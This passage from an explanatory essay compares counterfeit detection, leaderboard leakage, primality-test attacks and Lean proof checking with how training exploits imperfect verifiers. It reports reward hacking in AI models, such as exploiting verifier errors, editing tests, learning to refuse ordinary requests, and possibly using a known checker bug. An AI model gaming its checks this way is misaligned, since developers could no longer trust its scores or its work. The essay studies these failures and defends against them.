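where *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Guessing gives a *d*′ of 0, and the researchers counted 1.25 as reasonably good. The right-hand column of the table converts each result into a catch rate, assuming that people wrongly reject 16 percent of genuine notes.

| What people could do | *d*′ | Fakes caught, at 16% wrong rejections |
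|---|---|---|
| Touch the note for about a second | 0.58 | 34% |
| See a picture for half a second | 0.86 | 44% |
| See and touch the note for about a second | about 1.8 | 79% |
| See and touch the note for up to 10 seconds | about 2.4 | 92% |

Looking at a picture for longer made no reliable difference, but handling a note for longer did. The pictures hardly showed the watermark or thread and could not show colors that change when a note is tilted, so the picture experiment probably understates what people can see on a real note. Counterfeit experts from central banks did much better than the public in both experiments. In an earlier Canadian study that van der Horst and colleagues cite, people caught 74 percent of fakes by touch, 87 percent by sight and 92 percent with both.

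The participants knew they were looking for fakes, whereas 70 percent of people in another Dutch survey said they had not deliberately checked a single note in five years. A third of the notes in the test were also fake, and people miss more of what they are searching for when it is rare. Van der Horst and colleagues cite experiments in which people missed a target more than four times as often when it appeared in 1 percent of images as when it appeared in half.

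Notes marked as film props therefore probably pass because nobody checks them. AI training doesn't have this problem, because the checker examines every answer it is given. But each check also gives the optimizer information about what passes.

### A secret on every banknote

Color copiers have a secret check for banknotes. In early 2002, Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, worked out that a Xerox color copier was refusing to copy banknotes because it detected a pattern of five small rings, which he had found on the €10 note. He named the pattern the *EURion constellation*, after the euro and Orion. It was also on the notes of many other countries, often disguised. On a British £20 note, the rings were the heads of musical notes. On some US notes, they are the zeros in small yellow numbers.

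The central banks had not announced what the rings were for, but they had printed them on billions of notes and put the detector in ordinary office copiers. Anyone could copy a sheet and find out at once whether it passed. A forger who knows about the rings can cover them before copying, and few people would notice they were missing from the fake. Central banks kept using the pattern because it still stops people who copy a note on impulse.

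Image-editing programs were harder to explain. Steven Murdoch, also at Cambridge, found in 2004 that Adobe Photoshop could recognize a banknote without the rings, so it had to be using something else. De Heij's list of the features a note needs also includes one feature for color copiers and another for scanners.

### How a hidden test leaks

A secret test can leak even if it reveals only a score. Suppose a contest has 10,000 hidden yes/no labels. Contestants submit sheets of guesses, and the organizer tells them what share of each sheet is right. A contestant who knows nothing about the questions can do the following:

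1. Fill in 400 sheets at random and submit them all.
2. Reverse every answer on any sheet that scores below half.
3. For each question, take the majority answer from the 400 sheets.

A random sheet typically gets about 40 more or 40 fewer answers right than the expected 5,000, so after the reversals each sheet is right about 50.4 percent of the time. On any given question, an average of 201.6 of the 400 sheets are right, with a standard deviation of 10. The majority is right when more than 200 sheets are right. That threshold is 0.16 standard deviations below the average, so with a normal approximation the majority has a 56.3 percent chance of being right.

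For *k* sheets and *n* labels, the expected score is approximately

Φ(√(2*k* / π*n*))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Random sheets submitted | Score on the 10,000 hidden labels | Score on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53.2% | 50% |
| 400 | 56.3% | 50% |
| 1,600 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 78.8% | 50% |

A score of 56.3 percent is more than 12 standard errors above chance, so it would be excellent evidence of skill if it were the contestant's only submission, but after 400 submissions it is no evidence of skill.

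Blum and Hardt (2015) describe this attack in *The Ladder*, a paper on leaderboards for machine learning contests. They defend against it by having the leaderboard show a new score only when a submission beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeat the old score. If the first sheet scores 50.2 percent and the margin is one point, only about 1 random sheet in 100 will change the leaderboard, so the contestant cannot tell which of the others scored above half.

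Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) propose another defense in *The reusable holdout*. An analyst works freely with one set of data, while a second set, the *holdout*, stays hidden. When the analyst tests an idea, a program compares the results on the two sets. If they are close, it reports only the result on the open set, so the analyst learns almost nothing new about the holdout. If they differ by more than a threshold, it reports the holdout result with random noise added. The program also limits how often it reveals such a difference.

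The test used 10,000 random labels and 10,000 variables unrelated to them. An analyst who used the holdout in the ordinary way to choose 500 variables got an apparent accuracy of more than 63 percent on it. The protected holdout showed the true accuracy, 50 percent.

Ordinary contestants seem to do much less damage than someone who submits the 400 random sheets only to get a higher score. Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, examined more than 100 contests on the website Kaggle and found little sign that repeated submissions had made the public scores misleading. Most contestants submit models that they hope will work, and such models tend to make similar mistakes.

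Reinforcement learning is also a search for a higher score, and it makes far more submissions. A run with 1,000 steps and 512 answers per step gets 512,000 scores from its checker. Even if the model never sees the test files or the judge's instructions, these scores determine every update, so training can exploit a hidden check's mistakes as easily as a public one's. A high score from that check is then no longer independent evidence that the answers are good, because the model has been trained to get it.

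Defenses that reveal fewer scores are poorly suited to training, which depends on scores that show which of several ordinary answers is better. A leaderboard that reports only new records doesn't provide those scores.

A hidden check stays useful longer if its scores never reach the training procedure. The panel of stronger judges in the rubric experiments could expose the training judges' mistakes because its grades had no effect on the model. Developers can still use such a check sparingly to make decisions. Suppose they save 20 versions of a model during training and keep the one with the best score on 10,000 hidden questions. If all 20 are equally good and right about half the time, then on average the winner's score will be too high by at most about 0.9 points. This small error grows if they use the same questions to choose between many training runs. Even when a test's content is secret,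 models may also recognize that they are being tested and behave differently.

### Choosing the test at random

A checker can publish its whole method and still be hard to fool if it chooses its questions at random after it has received the item. The Rabin–Miller test for prime numbers works this way. Unlike the simpler Fermat test, which some composite numbers pass for every base, it has no composites that always pass. For any odd composite, at most a quarter of the possible bases give the wrong answer. If the checker draws *k* bases at random, the chance of accepting a composite is at most

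1/4^*k*

With ten bases, the probability is less than one in a million, even if an adversary picked the number and knows exactly how the test works.

For example, 2,047 is 23 × 89, but it passes the primality test with base 2. The test first raises the base to the power 1,023 and takes the remainder after dividing by 2,047. Since 2¹¹ is 2,048, it leaves remainder 1, and so does 2¹⁰²³, because 1,023 is a multiple of 11. A checker that always used base 2 would therefore accept 2,047 every time. Only 242 of the 2,046 possible bases give this wrong result, so a test with a random base rejects 2,047 about 88 percent of the time.

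A longer fixed list of bases doesn't solve the problem. The composite 1,373,653 passes the test with bases 2 and 3, and 3,215,031,751 passes with 2, 3, 5 and 7. In 1995, François Arnault published a method for constructing such numbers, along with a 397-digit composite that passes for all 62 prime bases below 307. If the checker instead drew 62 bases at random, its chance of accepting Arnault's number would be less than 1 in 10³⁷.

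Keeping the list of bases secret would help until somebody discovered it. Random bases don't need this secrecy, because the adversary has to choose the number before anyone knows which bases the checker will use.

Software developers have made this mistake in practice. In *Prime and Prejudice*, Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues (2018) attacked the prime tests in widely used cryptographic software and built composites that several programs always accepted. OpenSSL, which helps secure much of the internet, chose its bases at random, but by default it used only two for large numbers. Two are enough for numbers picked at random, because very few large composites pass for close to a quarter of bases, which is the maximum. The researchers built 2,048-bit composites that did, and OpenSSL accepted them 1 time in 16, although its documentation gave an error rate of 1 in 2⁸⁰.

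Random tests protect a checker this well only if every bad item fails a large share of them. Mathematicians have proved this for composite numbers, but there is no such guarantee for computer programs. A program that fails on one input in a million will pass almost any random set of tests. Renaming the trains, as Helff and colleagues did, works more like the prime test. If the checker picks the new names after the model has answered, a list of the old names fails every time. However many of these verdicts the model receives, they won't help it write a list that passes.

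### What the training record cannot show

Developers often have no such test and must use a verifier they know makes mistakes. Moya and colleagues prove that the record of the training run is not enough to find the errors the verifier accepted. They assume that the record contains every prompt, answer and verdict, and all the model's internal numbers and how they changed, but no other information about which answers are correct.

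They compare a world in which every answer the verifier accepts is correct with one in which some accepted answers are wrong. The model, the verifier and all the random choices are the same in both, so the model writes the same first answer, the verifier gives the same verdict, and the model changes in the same way. The same happens with every later answer, so the two worlds end with identical records.

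Any alarm that works from the record therefore goes off in both worlds or in neither, so its chance of detecting errors where they exist equals its chance of a false alarm where they don't (Proposition 4.1).

Proposition 4.2 shows that knowing that errors exist doesn't help identify them. Say the verifier accepts answers A and B, and exactly one of them is wrong. The record is the same whichever one is wrong. So for any method of labeling accepted answers from the record, and any accepted answer, there is a possible world in which the method mislabels that answer at least half the time.

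By Proposition 4.3, no method that uses only the record can be sure of reducing errors without also reducing correct answers, even if it doesn't try to identify the errors. Training should make A less common if A is wrong, but the same change removes correct answers if B is wrong.

Moya and colleagues illustrated this by simulating a method that penalizes large reward gradients. They scored each run in two ways, swapping which group of accepted answers counted as correct. Training succeeded if it both reduced errors and increased correct answers. Without the penalty, it always succeeded under the first scoring and never under the second. With a strong penalty, it sometimes succeeded under the second but never under the first. No version succeeded under both scorings at any point.

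These results rule out a general method for finding a verifier's mistakes from its verdicts alone, however many verdicts there are. They don't apply to a monitor that knows something about the task. A person who sees the expected test outputs written into a program can tell that it is cheating because they know what the program was supposed to do, and that knowledge isn't in the record.

### Correcting errors with audits

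Developers can get the missing information from an *audit*, a slower and more reliable examination of some of the accepted answers. Moya and colleagues worked out how to use the results. The simplest correction adjusts the model after each training step to make the errors found in the audit less likely. But the model uses the same internal numbers for all its answers, so this correction can make correct answers less likely too.

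They therefore keep only the part of the correction at right angles to the direction that raises the verifier's acceptance rate fastest, so the correction has no immediate effect on that rate. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, the accepted answers are all the correct ones plus some errors, so any probability the correction takes from those errors must go to correct answers.

Theorem 5.1 states when this works. The errors become rarer if the correction is stronger than the verifier's pressure toward them, which depends on the same growth condition as before. The theorem also limits the hacked share *q* at time *t*:

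*q*(*t*) ≤ e^(−λκ*t*) × *q*(0) + (*D* / 4λκ) × (1 − e^(−λκ*t*))

*D* is the greatest pressure toward errors during training, λ is the strength of the correction, and κ measures how effectively the correction can move the model away from errors. The left-hand term is the remainder of the initial errors, which soon disappears. The right-hand term is the error that the verifier's pressure can maintain. With *D* = 1, the hacked share can settle as high as 25 percent when λκ = 1, but no higher than 5 percent when λκ = 5.

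The theorem assumes that the audits cover every error the model makes, and that training follows an exact, smooth path. To see what happens without these assumptions, the researchers returned to the small language model that had learned to get only the last two digits right. They audited each accepted answer with a fixed probability. When they audited a quarter of the answers, they counted each error they found four times, so the correction was right on average. The table gives averages over five runs.

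| Training | Accepted answers audited | Correct answers | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| Verifier's reward only | None | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| With the simple correction | All | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| With the right-angle correction | All | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| With the simple correction | A quarter | 96.1% | 3.4% |
| With the right-angle correction | A quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |

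With the same flawed verifier, audits turned a collapse into near-perfect performance. The more elaborate correction did no better in the end than the simple one, but it improved faster. With full auditing, it reached 85.0 percent accuracy on a separate set of prompts after 5 of the 20 rounds, compared with 65.6 percent for the simple correction.

The results with full auditing are not very surprising, because a developer who can check every accepted answer hardly needs the verifier. The results with partial auditing are more useful. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers took an average of 72 audits per run instead of 293 and kept about 97 percent of the improvement. The task was simple, though, and a program supplied the audit results without mistakes. Human auditors would be slower and sometimes wrong.

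The audits were also random, so no kind of accepted error could always escape them. In a separate simulation with a small neural network, Moya and colleagues audited a fixed list of answers instead. When the list was short, errors remained common at the end of training. But if developers randomly audit only a tiny share of answers, each error they find has to count for a great many others, so a single correction may push the model the wrong way.

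Central banks run something like an audit when they examine the notes that return to them, but the results don't change how forgers behave unless someone acts on them. In the experiments by Moya and colleagues, the audit results changed the model directly, which made them part of its reward. If an auditor made the same mistake every time, the model could then learn to exploit it, just as it could exploit a mistake in the verifier. Developers who train on audits therefore need to keep some of them out of training to find out whether the model has really improved.

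## Checks on the property itself

A model can exploit a repeated mistake in an audit, because some items pass without having the target property. A forger or model can pass a direct check of that property only by producing an item that has it. Whether a direct check is possible depends on the kind of property.

### Gold coins and banknotes

A buyer who wants gold can *assay* a coin, or measure how much gold it contains. In a traditional fire assay, the assayer weighs a small piece of the coin, adds some silver, wraps both in lead foil and heats them in a porous cup. The lead melts and reacts with the air, and the cup soaks it up along with any copper or other cheap metal, leaving a bead of gold and silver. Nitric acid dissolves the silver, and the assayer weighs the remaining gold. If 250 milligrams of coin leave 229 milligrams of gold, the coin is about 22 carat.

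Knowing every step of this test doesn't help a forger, because the sample has to contain 229 milligrams of gold to leave 229 milligrams in the cup. But the result covers only the piece the assayer melted, so a bar with a tungsten core passes if the sample comes from the outer layer. Weighing the whole bar and measuring its volume won't expose the core either, because tungsten is almost exactly as dense as gold.

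For a banknote, no such test exists even in principle. The target property is that the central bank issued the note, which depends on what certain people decided in the past. Two notes could be identical atom for atom even though only one was authorized. A laboratory can only infer from the paper and ink who probably made the note.

### The Portuguese banknote fraud

In 1925 a Portuguese swindler, Artur Alves Reis, put notes of this kind into circulation. According to Wigan's *The Effects Of The 1925 Portuguese Bank Note Crisis* (2004), he planned the scheme in jail, where he learned that the Bank of Portugal had no department responsible for catching duplicate serial numbers. He forged the paperwork instead of the notes, with contracts stating that the Bank had authorized an extra issue for the colony of Angola. In December 1924 an associate, Karel Marang, took the scheme to Waterlow and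 Sons, the London firm that had printed the Bank's 500-escudo notes and still had the plates.

Waterlow's chairman wrote to the Bank for permission, but he let Marang deliver the letter, and Reis forged the reply. Spink's *THE PORTUGUESE BANKNOTE CASE*, an auction house's account, adds that Waterlow's agent in Lisbon kept objecting and that the chairman dismissed his concerns. The chairman did write to the Bank directly once, but the letter never arrived.

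Waterlow charged £1,500 for the first 200,000 notes, or about two old pence for a note worth about £5. Engraved plates and heavy presses make forgery expensive, but Reis got to use both for the same price a central bank paid. He later ordered 380,000 more notes.

Physical inspection could not help. One bank manager doubted a note and asked the Bank of Portugal about it, but according to Wigan, the Bank answered that the note was fine. In May 1925 the Bank publicly denied rumors of forgery.

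Other evidence finally raised suspicion. A Lisbon newspaper asked how a new bank that Reis had founded could lend so much without taking deposits. A teller at a money changer's in Porto noticed that brand-new notes there were out of numerical order and that his employers were destroying records. Reis had ordered the notes shuffled to make them look less suspicious. Over a weekend in December, officials went through the stocks of notes in Porto and found four pairs with matching numbers.

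Reis could hardly have avoided duplicates. He had worked out the Bank's numbering from notes in circulation, but 90,000 of his first 200,000 notes had prefixes that the Bank had never issued. He held those back because he thought the Bank would notice them, so the notes he spent had the same numbers as genuine notes.

A duplicate is invisible to anyone who looks at one note at a time. By the end, about 210,000 of Reis's notes were circulating with 600,000 genuine ones. If the notes were well mixed and each of his had one genuine twin, a random sample of *n* notes would contain on average about

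210,000 × (*n* / 810,000)²

matching pairs.

| Notes compared | Matching pairs expected |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.003 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 32 |

Comparing ten times as many notes reveals a hundred times as many matching pairs, so a central bank could find matches that a shop almost certainly never would.

The Bank recalled every note of that design and exchanged it for other money. By December 16 it had redeemed 715,577 notes but had issued only 600,000, so the count alone proved that at least 115,577 were unauthorized. Spink puts the final total of unauthorized notes at 209,718. Casemine's *Waterlow & Sons Ltd v. Banco de Portugal*, a summary of the court case that followed, says the Bank exchanged good notes for 207,706 of them.

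The notes may have differed slightly from genuine ones. The Evening Star's *A COLOSSAL FRAUD* (1939) says experts could not tell them apart. But Spink reports that Waterlow explained how to separate them before the first deadline for exchanging notes, and an English court reduced the Bank's damages because it thought the Bank could have separated them sooner. Waterlow, however, had printed both batches and knew how they differed.

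The House of Lords restored the full award of £610,392 in 1932 by three votes to two. The majority reasoned that a central bank parts with real purchasing power when it issues a note, even if the note can't be exchanged for gold. The two dissenting judges would have given the Bank only its printing costs, £8,922.

### Records and signatures

A central bank could protect against Reis's scheme by letting anyone look up a note's serial number. This would expose an invented number, but a copied number would still pass unless the record also showed where the original note was or whether somebody had already redeemed it.

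A *digital signature* lets people check who authorized something without asking the issuer each time. The issuer signs with a secret key and publishes a matching key for checking. In a toy version of one common method, the issuer publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret. To sign the serial number 5, the issuer raises 5 to the power 7, which gives 78,125, and divides by 33. The remainder, 14, is the signature. Anyone can check it by raising 14 to the power 3, which gives 2,744, and dividing by 33. The remainder is 5, which matches the serial number.

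A forger could work out the secret by factoring 33 into 3 × 11. Real systems commonly use a 617-digit number, which nobody is known to be able to factor, and process the message first to block other attacks. The whole check can then be public, because knowing how to verify a signature doesn't help anyone produce one.

But a signature doesn't prevent copying. A signed digital banknote and its copy are the same string of numbers, so the issuer still needs a record of which notes people have spent. A forger can also deceive the signer. If Waterlow had held a signing key as well as the plates, it would have signed Reis's notes. A digital signature would have been more useful on the Bank's letter to Waterlow, because Reis could imitate the governor's handwriting but could not have computed the signature.

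It also matters who controls the key. Reis tried to buy the Bank of Portugal, the only institution that could start proceedings against forgers of its notes. With control of the Bank, he could have obtained valid authorization for anything. Wigan says Reis needed 45,000 voting shares and had 10,000 when the scheme collapsed.

Records can also help when an AI developer cares about how a model produced its answer. For example, a log of the model's searches might show that it copied a bug fix from the internet. But records of origin, even signed ones, don't establish that an answer is correct.

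### A proof that nobody had to read

Everything that makes a mathematical proof valid is in the proof itself. A *formal proof* starts from axioms, the basic assumptions of mathematics, and reaches each further statement by fixed rules. One rule lets anyone who has proved "A" and "if A then B" conclude "B". A program can apply this rule by comparing symbols, without understanding what A or B means.

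*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes Lean as the most popular language among mathematicians for writing such proofs. Lean checks the steps with a fairly small program called the *kernel*. People and AI models can use any method to find a proof, since the kernel checks the result.

A statement follows from the axioms if a chain of valid steps leads from the axioms to it. A proof checker tests for this property directly by checking each step. If its kernel works correctly, it accepts only valid proofs, so training a model to get proofs accepted can only reward real proofs.

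The largest demonstration so far came on November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all but the "trivial" zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers lie on a single line. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge posted a four-page note and released the proof itself only as Lean code, so there was no paper to referee.

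The code ran to 17 million lines, which would take a person about 16 years to read at one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day. But the kernel checks every step the theorem depends on, and rejects the proof if even one is wrong. A rater who has time to check only a few claims in an answer can miss false ones mixed in with true ones, but extra lines in a proof don't cause the kernel to miss an error. Any lines the theorem doesn't need are harmless.

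*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports one set of checks by an outside mathematician. All 175,187 files compiled and passed Lean's kernel, and nanoda, an independently written kernel, accepted the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the results depend on. On November 25 a group at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, that proved the same five theorems and passed the same kinds of checks.

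### What people still had to check

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct a day after the release. The certification needed more than a successful run of the kernel, because Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement somebody intended (Lean Language Reference, *Validating a Lean Proof*).

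Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* ≥ 3, then *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* ≠ *c*^*n*

In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake would be noticed because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the statement mistakenly required *n* to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify, and the kernel would accept a one-line proof. A model rewarded for proving statements it wrote itself could learn to make mistakes like that.

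Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had published a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis as part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit it. Experts had examined the statement, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

The release also included a proof of a generalized hypothesis about related functions, with its own statements. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the twenty-odd lines that state the theorems and shows why their details matter. Two of the statements would be false without a strict inequality that excludes genuine zeros lying off the line. People therefore had to read about twenty lines very carefully, along with the definitions those lines rely on, instead of 17 million lines.

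The part that people must read is sometimes much longer. Xena describes a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the theorem. Code can also prove less than readers assume. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

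A related mistake is to treat a Lean proof as a check on a written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION*, point out that an AI system translating a written proof into Lean can change the argument until it passes. They show that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, where the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. In such a case the kernel checks the theorem as stated in Lean, but the written argument could still contain an error. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This is a worst-case result, and mathematicians resolve most ambiguities without much trouble.

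Extra assumptions are easier to find. Lean lets an author declare new axioms and use the placeholder `sorry` for a missing proof. A "proof" that assumed the Riemann hypothesis would be logically valid but worthless. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and in Rubinstein's check the list contained only Lean's three standard axioms.

### When the kernel is wrong

The kernel is also a program and can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it, but it was not valid. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that in certain definitions the kernel dropped some inputs without checking them. A proof could put nonsense in those inputs and derive a contradiction, from which any statement follows.

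The false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, which did check those inputs but had an unrelated bug. The part of the proof that Lean's kernel didn't check contained an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but couldn't rule out that the model had seen a report of the nanoda bug. Lean's developers published a fix for the kernel an hour after they received a report.

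Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, wrote that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI cybersecurity system had found further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda, an independent checker, had caught all of them. This came close to a counterexample, but the mistakes were found in a deliberate search for bugs, so Paulson's point about proofs that people had actually believed still stood.

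Lean's developers have since proved a kernel correct. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes the kernel, con-leche, which Claude wrote under close supervision, along with a proof that con-leche can't accept a contradiction. The official kernel checked that proof, which assumes that set theory is consistent. Bugs could remain in the software that turns con-leche into a running program, so the developers also made a version in another programming language.

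The Riemann proof passed both versions and the official kernel. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran these checks on an exported file that contained no runnable code, so a malicious program hidden in the 17 million lines could not have interfered. The precaution makes sense for the output of any strong optimizer, since models in coding tasks sometimes edit the tests meant to check them.

### Studying or copying

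Few checkers come this close to the target property. For the rest, a designer can still ask whether people will respond by improving or by gaming. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019) studied this question in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, using a model in which a person divides limited effort among several activities. The evaluator sees only the results, such as grades, and chooses how to combine them into a score.

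Suppose each hour of studying raises a student's homework grade by 2 points and each hour of copying raises it by 3. A student who cares only about the grade will copy, because 40 minutes of copying raises it as much as an hour of studying. Changing the pass mark or the scale won't help, as long as a higher grade is never worse for the student.

Now add an exam. An hour of studying raises the exam grade by 2 points too, while an hour spent preparing hidden notes raises it by 4 and does nothing for the homework grade. If homework has weight *w* in the final score and the exam has weight 1 − *w*, an hour of each activity adds

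- studying: 2*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2
- copying homework: 3*w*
- preparing hidden notes: 4(1 − *w*)

| Weight on homework | Studying | Copying | Hidden notes | Best use of an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0 | Copying |
| 60% | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.6 | Studying |
| 40% | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.4 | Hidden notes |
| 0% | 2.0 | 0 | 4.0 | Hidden notes |

Studying is the best strategy whenever homework counts for more than half but less than two thirds of the score. Cheating would be better if only one grade counted, but studying raises both grades, while each way of cheating raises only one.

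Kleinberg and Raghavan also work out when every scoring rule fails. Suppose the notes raised the exam grade by 7 points an hour. The student could gain 2 homework points with 40 minutes of copying and 2 exam points with about 17 minutes on the notes. That would earn the same points as an hour of studying in about 57 minutes, so no rule that rewards higher grades, however complicated, could make studying the best choice. They also prove that whenever some rule of this kind works, a simple weighted sum works too.

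A teacher in this position has to change what the grades measure. If students had to explain their homework aloud, for example, copying might add almost nothing to their grades. The model also assumes that the evaluator knows how much each activity raises each grade. In AI training, those rates can change as the AI learns new tricks, so a weighting that favored honest work early in training may not do so later.

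### Causes and companions

The example assumed that studying is an improvement and copying isn't. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020) call a change in someone's features an improvement if it causes the desired outcome to get better, and gaming if it raises the score without doing so. The designer often has only records of which features go with good results, and the paper shows that these records aren't enough to tell improvement from gaming.

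Suppose half the students in a class write a summary after every lesson, and they average 70 on the final exam, compared with 60 for the rest. Writing summaries might add 10 points, or it might add nothing, and keen students might both write summaries and study more. The records are the same either way. If the teacher starts giving credit for summaries and everyone writes them, the class average rises from 65 to 70 in the first case and stays at 65 in the second.

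Miller and colleagues prove that any general procedure for designing scores that lead to improvement must solve a problem of causal inference. In outline, suppose a procedure always found such a score when one existed. Someone could give it a single feature and an outcome and see whether it found a way to improve the outcome by rewarding the feature. The result would reveal whether the feature causes the outcome, which correlations alone can't generally show.

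The teacher could find out by having a random half of the class write summaries. AI developers can run similar experiments with few resources. For example, researchers tested whether style itself made an answer better by rewriting answers to add jargon or flattery and asking people to compare the versions.

A feature can encourage improvement without causing the target property. A high exam grade doesn't cause a student to know more, but students who can't cheat have to learn the material to get one. If the score measures the target property itself, the designer doesn't need to know what causes what, because anything that raises the score is an improvement by definition.

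### Properties without a direct test

Most properties people care about have no such test. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in a few lines of Lean, given the right definitions, but nobody can define good medical advice or a fair summary of a dispute that briefly, and a longer definition would probably be another rubric. Even in mathematics, Lean's kernel can check that a theorem is true but not that it is interesting.

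Direct checks are becoming available for more tasks. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work, according to Hales. In 2026 Anthropic produced 13 million lines of Lean for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Some software has requirements precise enough for the same approach. But faster proofs don't make it easier to decide what to prove, and for most software the hard part is writing down everything users would want from it.

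A perfect check on one property can also leave another neglected. The kernel gave no credit for making the Riemann proof understandable, and mathematicians began that work only after the proof had passed. Two days after the release, the draft guide that Rubinstein wrote with the help of three AI models had reached 265 pages, but the main inequality still depended on thirteen hypotheses that the guide did not prove.

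## Combining checks, attacking them before use and replacing them

Few properties have a test as direct as Lean's kernel, so designers often use several imperfect checks together. If two checks each miss 10 percent of fakes and their errors are independent, a fake gets past both only 1 percent of the time. If the same trick is behind every miss, the pair still misses 10 percent, and the second check adds nothing. In general, the pair misses

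0.01 + 0.09ρ

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Even a correlation of 0.2 nearly triples the miss rate, to 2.8 percent.

Testing a banknote with an iodine pen and feeling its paper have strongly correlated errors, because both test the paper. A counterfeit $100 note printed on a bleached $5 note passes both. Checking the portrait in the watermark adds more protection than another test of the paper would.

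The next table shows a hypothetical example in which 10,000 fakes go through checks that each miss 10 percent. In the two columns on the right, 200 of the fakes use a trick that defeats every check, and all other errors are independent.

| Checks a fake must pass | Accepted if all errors are independent | Accepted if 200 use the shared trick | Share of those that use the trick |
|---|---|---|---|
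| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20% |
| 2 | 100 | 265 | 75% |
| 3 | 10 | 205 | 97% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 200 | nearly 100% |

Adding checks beyond the second hardly helps. More checks also change what an optimizer learns. With one check, most accepted fakes pass because of unrelated accidents, which are hard to repeat, but with three, nearly all the reward for fakes goes to a single trick that works every time, and forgers who notice this will stop making the other kinds. Still, three checks accept about a fifth as many fakes as one does, so a short training run is less likely to find an error it can exploit.

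Requiring every check to accept an item also rejects more genuine ones. If each of three independent checks rejects 5 percent of genuine items, together they reject 14 percent. A majority vote would reject only 0.7 percent, but it would accept 2.8 percent of fakes, compared with 0.1 percent when all three must accept.

### Ensembles of reward models

An *ensemble* is a group of models whose scores a designer combines. Coste and colleagues tested ensembles of reward models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large "gold" model in place of human judges. They trained several reward models on the same comparisons from different random starting points, then combined the scores using cautious rules. One rule used the lowest score, and another subtracted a penalty when the models disagreed.

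Say five reward models each give one answer 3 points, while another answer gets 6 points from four of them and −1 from the fifth. The second answer has the higher average, 4.6 to 3, but the first has the higher minimum, 3 to −1. Choosing by the lowest score protects against an answer that exploits a quirk of some models but not all. In the experiments, cautious rules like this one almost eliminated overoptimization with best-of-*n* sampling. They also reduced it in reinforcement learning, where adding a small KL penalty prevented it without lowering performance.

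Eisenstein and colleagues reached a more guarded conclusion in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). Reward models that gave similar scores to ordinary answers often gave different scores to the unusual ones that optimization produced, so combining the models in an ensemble helped. Ensembles worked better when each member had its own pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, than when the members differed only in fine-tuning. But neither kind eliminated reward hacking, because all the members shared some errors. For example, models trained to be helpful still drifted toward writing lists.

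Averaging has a similar limit. If the errors of *k* reward models have equal variance and correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

1/*k* + (1 − 1/*k*)ρ

times that of a single model. With a correlation of 0.5, five models reduce it to 60 percent and a hundred models only to about 50 percent.

A high score from a verifier that was not used in training is also weak evidence if that verifier may share the training verifier's errors. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the model that had learned to refuse ordinary requests still scored well with GPT-4.1, which had no part in its training.

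Test suites can be easier to keep separate. The weak and large test sets that Zhang compared had no tests in common on 313 of 378 tasks, so the large set could expose bugs that the weak one rewarded. In an exploratory follow-up, Zhang asked two leading AI models to judge wrong programs that had passed the weak tests. The models were poor at recognizing such errors in their own programs, and even the best judge did much worse on these errors than on those by a weaker model. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a model is a poor second check on its own work.

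### Adding a different kind of check

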